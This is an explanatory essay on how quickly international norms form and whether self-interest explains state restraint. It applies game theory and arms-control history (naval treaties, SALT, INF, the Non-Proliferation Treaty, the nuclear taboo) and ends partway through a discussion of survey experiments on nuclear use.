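# How Fast International Norms Form, and Whether Self-Interest Drives Restraint

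## What is an international norm, and when has one formed?

An international norm is an expectation states share about how they should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Governments have long turned to norms when a new technology made war or rivalry more dangerous. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list limits on the crossbow in eleventh-century Europe, on expanding bullets in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and later limits on chemical weapons, land mines and nuclear arms. They describe similar efforts under way for military uses of artificial intelligence.

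Whenever rules are proposed for a technology, people ask how long the rules will take and why a state that could gain from the technology would agree to limit it. In *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, the American political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) estimated that states took about two decades to reach their first agreements to limit conflict in the nuclear era. He also argued that states accept limits largely because the limits serve their interests. Testing either claim requires defining some terms.

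### Norms, laws and habits

Many later scholars use the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*: a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, divides that definition into three parts: an actor, an action, and a shared sense that this actor ought to take this action. Drinking coffee in the morning is only a routine for American adults, because nobody shames those who don't. A principle that names no actor is a moral principle rather than a norm. A society may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets and still have no one to blame for homelessness, because the principle assigns the duty to no one in particular. Her test is whether one could point to a violator. "Hospitals should be safe from computer attacks" fails because it doesn't say who must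 do what, while "A state ought not to attack another state's hospitals by computer in peacetime" passes because any state that did so would be the violator.

A norm can be unwritten, and Nye gives the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example. In the decade after Hiroshima, the American armed forces treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment and fielded nuclear artillery and atomic land mines. In 1954 and 1955, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and islands near Taiwan, would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused, partly because he feared consequences he could not foresee, and over time that kind of caution became a norm. Yet he would not formally pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because he wanted the Soviet Union, which had larger conventional forces, to stay unsure whether he would.

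A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for instance, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Governments sign a treaty first and ratify it later. It begins to bind them when it enters into force, often once a set number of states have ratified it.

Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that are not legally binding. For example, in July 2015 government-nominated experts advising the UN Secretary-General issued a report proposing that states refrain from computer attacks on certain civilian targets in peacetime. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the report, but a state did not break the law merely by ignoring it.

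Customary international law is unwritten but binding. According to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), it arises from "a general practice that is accepted as law". The practice must be general, and states must accept it as law. For example, states give a serving head of state of another country immunity from their criminal courts because they believe the law requires it. Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting head of state is only a habit, because hosts do it regularly but feel no legal duty to do so. The red carpet example comes from *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts.

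Nye describes norms as non-binding, as do Sweijs and Romansky, which distinguishes norms from law. Applied strictly, this definition would exclude the test ban treaty from the history of nuclear norms, and Nye himself groups treaties with state practice and codes when he surveys the limits on cyber conflict. A broader definition that includes law is better suited to studying how fast norms form. Still, the existence of a law does not prove that a norm exists. Jurkovich points out that writing a right to health into a treaty does not automatically create the matching expectation, even among the states that ratified it.

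### How a norm survives being broken

A norm can persist even when states break it, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what governments say about their conduct. In the 1990s the United States kept using land mines in South Korea while a campaign to ban them gathered support, and American officials explained at length why they felt compelled to. Without a norm, they would have had nothing to explain. Defining a norm by changed behaviour would also make it impossible to test whether norms change behaviour, because the answer would always be yes.

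This test is weak because governments can profess a norm without changing their behavior. Sweijs and Romansky describe this as "norm signalling", which governments use to gain reputation or a seat in the discussion. Other governments break a norm outright and present the breach as compliance. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted that without transparency about what states do in cyberspace, nobody can tell "aspirational norms" from actual ones.

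Silence after a breach is also evidence about whether a norm has formed. In December 2015, five months after the experts' report on cyber norms, an attack hit the Ukrainian power system. Many observers blamed Russia, which had a member in the expert group. Nye found it noteworthy that the attack prompted no debate about whether it went against the report. He suggests Russia could have argued that a peacetime rule didn't cover its conflict with Ukraine, but nobody accused it of breaking the rule, so it didn't have to. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, this missing argument is stronger evidence against the norm than the attack itself.

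### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's "life cycle" in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people advance the norm at each stage, for different reasons.

The emergence of a norm depends on norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct who set out to persuade governments. Henry Dunant of Geneva came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 convinced that armies should treat the wounded and those who nurse them as neutral. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that empathy, altruism and belief in an ideal explain such people's efforts better than personal gain does. Their audience has other concerns, and the Red Cross had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

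If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which others follow without much further persuasion. This rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted it. In the cascade that follows, the main actors are the states that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and campaign networks. They socialise other governments by praising those that conform and censuring those that don't, sometimes with sanctions or rewards. Governments conform because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, because they want to belong, and because their leaders like others to think well of them.

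A norm is internalised when people stop arguing about it. Few now debate, for example, whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. Professions and bureaucracies sustain the norm by training each new intake in it, and repetition turns it into habit. Conformity becomes almost automatic, and motive in the ordinary sense fades. The strongest norms are therefore the hardest to see, because governments no longer explain why they follow them.

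Many norms never get that far. The temperance campaign against alcohol was powerful and shared many organisers with the campaign for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. Nye, who in 2017 placed cyber norms largely in the first stage, warned that there is no way to measure time in the cycle and no guarantee that a cycle will occur at all. Norms can also regress when relations between states become hostile. Sweijs and Romansky call the process non-linear. *Norms and Norm Contestation* faults the model for confining norm entrepreneurs to the early stage and for treating each state as a single actor. The stages are much more useful for describing where a norm stands on a given date than for predicting when it will reach the next stage.

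### Starting and stopping the clock

The time a norm takes to form can be measured only after specifying a starting event and a finishing event. The choice of events can make the result several times longer or shorter.

In an invented case, engineers in year 0 build the first ground-based laser that blinds satellites. A state first uses one in year 6, and a government proposes a ban at the United Nations in year 9. Forty states issue a declaration against the laser in year 12. A larger group signs a treaty in year 15, and the treaty enters into force in year 19. The last major power to deploy the laser withdraws it in year 27. The table gives the formation time in years for each pair of events.

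| Clock starts at | Declaration (year 12) | Signature (year 15) | Entry into force (year 19) | Changed behaviour (year 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (year 0) | 12 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| First use (year 6) | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| First proposal (year 9) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

The history is the same in every cell, yet a pessimist can report 27 years and an optimist three.

Real cases have the same problem. Finnemore and Sikkink say women's suffrage took over eighty years to emerge as an international norm, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states had adopted it. But they also say that no international campaign existed until 1904, and counting from then gives 26 years. For cyber conflict, Nye considers counting from the start of the internet in the 1970s but prefers the late 1990s, when economies and armed forces had come to depend on it. His choice is reasonable,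 but it also puts cyber cooperation in 2017 about two decades in, in line with his nuclear figure.

It is no easier to date when a norm has finished forming. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that where a treaty exists, its entry into force may be a useful proxy for when enough states share the norm. Unwritten norms have no such date. The UN General Assembly requires no particular duration for customary law, though the International Law Commission adds that some time must pass, since there is no such thing as "instant custom". Behaviour can also change before governments put a norm into words, although it changes last in the case of the laser. Eisenhower held back from using nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, some three decades before American and Soviet leaders agreed in words that nuclear war must never be fought. The date of a declaration shows how fast governments can agree on a text, not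 how fast they stop doing something.

### Two games about restraint

A state shows restraint when it forgoes or limits something it is able to do and could gain from in the short run. Whether a self-interested state would choose restraint depends on what it expects its rival to do, and game theory models such choices as games. Finnemore and Sikkink note that liberal theorists of international relations borrowed two of these games from economics, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (also called the trust game), to argue that even self-interested states could cooperate.

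Suppose states A and B must each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, either to hold back from building a weapon or to defect by building it. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| A defects, B holds back (temptation) | 5 | 2 |
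| Both hold back (mutual restraint) | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect (mutual defection) | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B defects (being exploited) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if state B holds back, state A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by switching alone.

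In the trust game, the only change is that a lone defector gets 2, perhaps because the weapon is nearly as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, while defecting is still the best reply to one that defects, so the game has two equilibria. Which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from defection. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above one half. A state that puts the chance at 40% will therefore build the weapon, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

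A norm is a shared expectation, so in the trust game it directly affects *p*, and good evidence that the rival will hold back is enough to make restraint worthwhile. A promise alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that intends to defect gets 2 if its rival believes the promise and holds back, but only 1 if the rival doesn't. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the rival will hold back increases the incentive to defect, because the gain from defecting is 2 against a state that holds back and 1 against a defector.

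### Two separate claims

Nye claims that states need decades to agree on rules for a disruptive technology, and that they hold back because restraint serves their interests. Both claims appear in a statement appended to *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022), a report from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the statement, norms for cyber risks will probably take a long time to develop, and will come less from good will than from each state's interest in coordinating with others, protecting its reputation and acting with caution.

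Norms could form slowly without self-interest driving restraint, and self-interest could drive restraint without norms forming slowly. The two claims are easy to confuse because a state that has to learn where its interests lie may well take years to do so. Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, yet Finnemore and Sikkink note that states typically had no self-evident interest in promoting norms about women's rights. Two governments that suddenly recognise a common danger might see their interests at once and settle within weeks, which would count against the claim about speed but not the one about motive. Evidence against the claim about motive would be a state keeping up a restraint that put it at a disadvantage and brought it no benefit, however long the norm had taken to form.

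The claim that self-interest drives restraint also needs a limit on what counts as self-interest. Finnemore and Sikkink say that one reason leaders follow norms is that they "want to think well of themselves". If self-interest includes that wish along with security and wealth, every act of restraint is self-interested by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim.

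## Why would a state restrain itself out of self-interest?

A self-interested state holds back when it would lose more than it would gain by breaking a restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 2 points by defecting against a rival that holds back. If it also lost 3 points when it alone defected, the payoffs would become those of the trust game.

Each of Nye's motives for restraint reflects a different way a state could harm itself by not showing restraint. In 2017 he named fear, external reputation and domestic pressure. In the 2022 Council on Foreign Relations report, he named coordination, reputation and prudence. Fear and prudence are much the same motive, so the two lists together give four: prudence, reputation, domestic pressure and coordination.

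### Nye's four motives

A state has an interest in coordination when it does best by following the same rule as everyone else, whichever rule that is. Two ships meeting head-on both need to know on which side to pass, and a captain who ignores the convention endangers his own ship, so nobody has to punish him. Nye applies the idea to the internet, where even adversaries need to communicate, and he favours a norm against attacking its core infrastructure. Coordination explains much less about weapons, because a state that secretly builds one doesn't endanger itself the way the captain does.

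A state may also restrain itself out of prudence, because its own action might harm it. Nye thinks the newness of cyber weapons makes governments more cautious, since nobody can be sure how an attack will spread. He cites research by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who found that wartime leaders had several times preferred conventional weapons because they could predict the effects. Such restraint needs no treaty or inspectors, but it lasts only as long as the fear of harm. In *Artificial intelligence and national security*, a 2024 column reprinted in the Oman Observer, Nye recalled that when countries agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, they commonly thought such weapons useless because disease could spread back to the attacker. He warned that synthetic biology may make it possible to build a weapon that kills one group and spares another.

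A state may restrain itself to protect its reputation with third parties. Nye counted 173 states that had ratified the biological weapons ban, so a government that wants such weapons must work in secret and expect wide condemnation if the secret leaks. The expected loss depends on the chance of a leak as well as on the severity of the condemnation. If exposure would lose a state 6 points and the chance of exposure is one half, the expected loss is 3, which is more than the 2 points it would gain by cheating. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 0.6 and the state cheats. The ban had weak verification, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in the 1970s.

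Domestic pressure can lead a state to restrain itself, because leaders may lose support if they break a norm their citizens believe in. Nye's examples are the nineteenth-century campaign against the slave trade and the twentieth-century campaign for human rights. He expects the pressure to be stronger in democracies, though he notes that the human-rights provisions of the Helsinki accords had some effect in authoritarian states too. This motive fits awkwardly into an account based on self-interest because, although leaders who give way to voters are protecting their own position, the voters who opposed the slave trade were not acting out of self-interest.

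### When does a rule make a difference?

If states follow only their interests, they might have behaved the same way without any rule. The American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner think this is usually the case with customary international law. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime, and jurisdiction at sea, and concluded that most supposed rules reflected a mere coincidence of interest.

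Their theory describes four patterns of behaviour that an observer might mistake for obedience to law. The table applies them to the hypothetical satellite-blinding laser from the previous section.

| Pattern | Why the states behave alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of interest | Each would act this way whatever the other did | Both leave the laser unbuilt because it costs too much |
| Coordination | Each wants to match the other | Both test only at agreed hours, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack |
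| Cooperation | Each gives up a gain now to keep the other's restraint later | Both could profit by blinding satellites, and each holds back while the other does |
| Coercion | A stronger state makes a weaker one comply | One state threatens sanctions until the other dismantles its laser |

Goldsmith and Posner compare coercion to predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss to drive out a small rival and deter the next one. A powerful state may likewise spend more on punishing a weak state than the quarrel is worth, because other weak states are watching. In three of the four examples the laser stays unused or disappears, so we cannot tell from the absence of attacks which pattern produced it. A shared expectation explains much of the states' behavior only in the coordination and cooperation cases.

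Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, also assumes that states are rational and selfish, but rejects Goldsmith and Posner's pessimism about law. He points out that they exclude any preference for obeying the law from a state's interests at the outset, so they cannot claim to have discovered that no such preference exists. He also doubts that a few case studies can support such broad claims. He cites another legal scholar, David Golove, who complained that the pair had guessed at motives from events despite "mountains" of direct evidence of what the decision-makers thought. Golove read the records of disputes between Britain and the United States over neutral shipping and found that customary law had mattered a good deal.

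Goldsmith and Posner doubt that a treaty can solve a prisoner's dilemma among many states, and they count the world trade rules as a failure. Guzman uses trade as a counter-example. Under those rules, a country that cuts a tariff for one member generally extends the cut to the rest. It may therefore give country A more than it gets back from A and make up the difference from country B, so every member can gain even if no two members give each other equal concessions. Guzman's argument is stronger, but trade is a favourable case for him because new tariffs are easy to detect. Importers notice a tariff the day they have to pay it, while other states may not notice a new missile so quickly.

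In later work, Guzman traced the harm a state suffers for breaking a rule to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity requires no sacrifice from the injured state, which merely stops keeping its own side of the bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the breaker's payoff from 5 to 1. Retaliation, such as sanctions, can lower it further, but it also hurts the state that imposes it, so the threat is harder to believe. A bad reputation leads other states to want more safeguards or better terms for themselves in future agreements with the breaker.

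For limits on weapons, reciprocity seems to matter most. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* relies on a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent's breach, because their domestic institutions made a treaty harder to drop, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Governments have sometimes written reciprocity into their commitments. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on gas warfare on the understanding that it would stop binding them if any country failed to comply.

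The threat of reciprocity is much weaker when a state can hide its breach. A weapons programme can stay hidden for years, whereas an army that uses a forbidden weapon on the battlefield reveals the breach.

### Why slow detection destroys cooperation

If the two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, we can calculate the effect of delay exactly. Let *T* be the temptation payoff (5), *R* the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and *P* the payoff from mutual defection (1). A state multiplies a payoff one period away by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, and a payoff two periods away by *d*². With *d* = 0.9, 10 points next period are worth 9 now. Governments have a high *d* if they are patient or expect the rivalry to last.

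Suppose each state restrains itself until it responds to a breach, then defects permanently. A breach goes unanswered for *k* periods, either because the victim has not noticed it or because it has not acted. The state that committed the breach receives a payoff of *T* in each of those periods and *P* in every later period.

Permanent restraint is worth

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*).

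A breach is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Restraint is at least as good as a breach when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ, which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a cheating state gains in each period before retaliation begins, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once it does. With the payoffs used here, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds. Its last column shows what a breach is worth to a state with *d* = 0.9, for which permanent restraint is worth 30.

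| Periods before an answer (*k*) | Lowest *d* for restraint | Value of a breach when *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 23.8 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 38.7 |

The same government that would never cheat if its rival responded after one period will cheat if the response takes twelve. With a longer delay, the government collects the high payoff for longer and gives less weight to the eventual punishment. At *d* = 0.9, a punishment that begins after twelve periods has only 28% of the weight of one that begins immediately. This government will comply if its rival responds within six periods, but it gains more by cheating if the response takes seven or more.

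A larger temptation also raises the minimum *d*. If *T* rises from 5 to 9, the fraction becomes 0.75, and a state whose breach would go unanswered for four periods needs a *d* of at least 0.93.

Detecting a violation does not end the delay, because the victim must also be willing to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on an opponent's violations and keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped. If that is right, *k* may be large even where intelligence is good.

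The formula also assumes that the victim discovers a breach in time to respond. The response window is the time a state has to respond to a rival's secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. If *k* is longer than this window, patience no longer encourages restraint, because the rival has no effective punishment to fear.

Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not assured. If two states each expect the other always to defect, both will always defect, and neither gains by changing course alone. Permanent punishment is also dangerous when states make mistakes. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. The restraint ended as Britain bombed Berlin in return and Hitler launched the Blitz.

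### Why states refuse inspection

Inspectors look like the solution to slow detection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom let them in. Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, some $2.7 trillion. In principle, rivals could negotiate the settlement that their weapons would have won them and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by opening its bases and factories to inspectors.

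Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they set it out in a model in which one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Secret arming does not pay if

*d*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *d*λ*G* − *c*.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapons, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is how much the two states together save under the deal compared with the punishment for breaking it. *G* is what the cheat gains by being newly armed instead of punished, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected net gain. Weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would shift the balance of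 power sharply, need closer monitoring. So do weapons that resemble civilian goods, because cheating is harder to tell from ordinary business.

More openness raises τ, but it also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

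Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation, because inspectors could watch everything and the other state could withdraw its concessions as soon as they saw a breach. Only one side can arm in the main model, but Coe and Vaynman extend it to two in an online appendix and get the same main results.

### The evidence from three arms races

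Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the starkest of these cases. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, so it needed intrusive inspections. But Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept, and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although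 Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The tapes are good evidence of why Saddam resisted inspection, but much weaker evidence that the war depended on the trade-off, since a government already trying to remove him might have found other grounds for war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one, so the naval treaties had no inspections. On land, a country with conscription could expand its army fast, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked the limits. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord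 of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on a British guarantee against Germany. The United States feared that inspections would tell Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines. The naval limits held down spending on big ships for over a decade while other arming continued.

During the Cold War, negotiations over an arms freeze failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which by then could count missiles in fixed silos without anyone's permission. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) negotiations. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American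 officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed to monitor a single production plant with a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The two sides then agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles.

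The warships are the most persuasive evidence here, because the same governments, in the same years, limited the weapons they could watch from outside and failed to limit those they couldn't. The Cold War comparisons are harder to interpret because other conditions changed too. By 1972 the Soviet Union had far more missiles than in 1964 and less to lose from a freeze, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power just as the second INF round began. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure what share of failed agreements the trade-off explains.

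Trachtenberg (2025) offers a rival explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that no meaningful agreement is possible, however good the inspections, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman reply in effect that good enough monitoring makes an adversary's aims irrelevant, since the adversary would be caught cheating before it profited. The INF Treaty counts against the strong form of Trachtenberg's claim, though it was signed when Soviet aims were changing.

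Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors would ease the problem, and that open societies should reach agreements with each other more easily. A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state had complied. But the state would have to trust that its enemy had not infiltrated the inspectorate, which is hard to expect after the UN inspections in Iraq.

### What Washington and Moscow gained from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

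The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that two hostile powers can share an interest in restraint. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had secretly told him that eight more might have one within a decade, among them Germany, Japan, India and China. Carl Robichaud (2023), in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes what followed as a "tacit partnership" between Washington and Moscow. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

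*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control both to keep a stable balance between them and to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both feared that such challenges could make war between them more likely. A new nuclear state could defy its patron, or start a crisis that dragged both superpowers in. Each also had reason to fear that the other would arm its allies.

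Under the treaty, states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology, and the other members promised not to acquire the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect civilian nuclear plants. The nuclear powers also promised to help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

| Party | What it gained | What it gave up |
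|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer nuclear-armed states, and a Soviet promise not to supply weapons | The option of arming its own allies, whose security it guaranteed instead |
| Soviet Union | Fewer nuclear-armed states, and an American promise not to arm West Germany or anyone else | The option of arming its own allies, whose nuclear ambitions it suppressed |
| Members without nuclear weapons | Matching promises from their neighbours, help with civilian nuclear power and, for allies, protection | The right to acquire nuclear weapons, and some privacy at civilian plants |

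Several of Goldsmith and Posner's patterns applied at once. The superpowers' interests largely coincided, though each still relied on the other not to give its friends nuclear weapons. Neighbours cooperated, since each could forgo the bomb more safely if the others did. The Latin American states, for example, set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone by treaty in 1967. The alliances also involved a good deal of coercion. Robichaud calls the arrangement transactional, because states that wanted American or Soviet protection had to give up their nuclear ambitions.

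States could also tolerate the inspections. Coe and Vaynman observe that reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, and that inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's other defences. The drawback was incomplete coverage, because each state declared which sites the IAEA could see. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme.

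Exporters of nuclear technology had a harder problem, because a country that refused to sell a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might only hand the contract to a competitor. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each supplier would like to make the sale but all are worse off if everyone sells. India's 1974 nuclear test made the danger plain. That year the suppliers drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and they began meeting as the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to set voluntary guidelines. According to Nye's Oman Observer column, the leading nuclear countries agreed in 1978 to restrain exports of the most sensitive facilities and knowledge, despite the Cold War. They gave up some lucrative business, but each gained some assurance that its competitors would not take the contracts it refused,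 and all of them faced fewer new nuclear states.

The condition for restraint in the repeated game helps explain why this could work. There were few suppliers, and they expected to keep dealing with one another for decades. A reprocessing plant is also hard to hide and slow to build, so the other suppliers had a fair chance of discovering a forbidden sale and responding before the buyer had a bomb.

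A year after India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA listed ten countries that might acquire nuclear weapons next. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since 1974, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force with limiting the spread, because they changed what a state stood to gain or lose by acquiring a bomb. He also thinks that a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of them. Because all of these developed together, it is impossible to tell from the number of nuclear states alone how much each contributed.

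The two superpowers were much less restrained with their own arsenals. The treaty's disarmament promise had no timetable, and neither government had as much interest in fulfilling it as in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, they had some 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

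## Is self-interest enough to explain the restraint we observe?

We have to decide what counts as an interest before we can test whether self-interest drives restraint, because a broad enough definition would cover every motive a government could have. Here a state's interests are its security and wealth. Reputation counts only where someone would plausibly reward the state for holding back or punish it for failing to. A leader's wish to stay in office also counts, as the leader's interest rather than the state's, but the wish to be a decent country does not.

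On this definition, the theory fails if a state holds back even though it expects a clear gain from a breach, the victim can't retaliate and third parties would do little about it. The rival view, that norms restrain states, is weakened if restraint lasts only until it requires a serious sacrifice. Many famous cases don't help us choose between the two views. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons, but either fear or morality could explain that.

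### Nuclear weapons and enemies that could not reply

Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are a better test. The United States fought in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991 without using the bomb, and it failed to win the first two wars. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald compared American decisions in these wars with the decision to bomb Japan in 1945. She argued that fear of retaliation could not explain the change. She concluded that officials had come, over the decades, to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and their use as both risky and wrong in itself.

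Some of her best evidence comes from men who disliked the taboo. In March 1953, during the Korean War, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in the National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Neither man seems to have felt bound by it, yet both treated it as an obstacle. This is good evidence that the norm existed, but it also fits self-interest, since other people's disapproval was a disadvantage to be weighed like any other.

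Accounts based on prudence rely on fewer assumptions. T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes non-use as a tradition that grew out of leaders' concern for consequences and reputation, and he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for it. Nuclear weapons were also less useful militarily than they sound. Before the 1991 war, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a study of what they could do to the Iraqi army. He wrote in his memoirs that damaging one armoured division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He showed the study to the defence secretary and then had it destroyed, which military utility alone does not obviously explain.

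Nye takes a middle position, in which early caution produced a norm and leaders now have to consider the harm they would suffer from breaking it. He doubts that this harm would matter as much to a new nuclear state such as North Korea. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) also describes a "usability paradox", in which a nuclear threat deters only if the state might carry it out. A government that relies on deterrence therefore has an interest in keeping the taboo incomplete. None of the 91 states that had signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 2022 possessed any.

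Historical records are unlikely to show whether self-interest is enough to explain restraint, because an official who rejects a nuclear strike usually gives several reasons at once. An experiment can vary those reasons one at a time.

### What the survey experiments found

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory, and varied the stated odds of success between respondents. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, but around half did when it was twice as likely to work. The odds should have mattered little if respondents had considered nuclear weapons unthinkable. Those who still objected mostly feared a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

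Ordinary polls had suggested that Americans were turning against the bomb. Approval of the bombing of Hiroshima fell from 85% in 1945 to 46% in 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). But Americans asked about Hiroshima today are judging a war that their country has already won. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to put respondents in a position closer to Truman's. In their scenario, as described in Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier in the Persian Gulf and kills 2,403 sailors, echoing Pearl Harbor. The United States must then choose between a ground assault on Tehran, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, and bombing an Iranian city to end the war.

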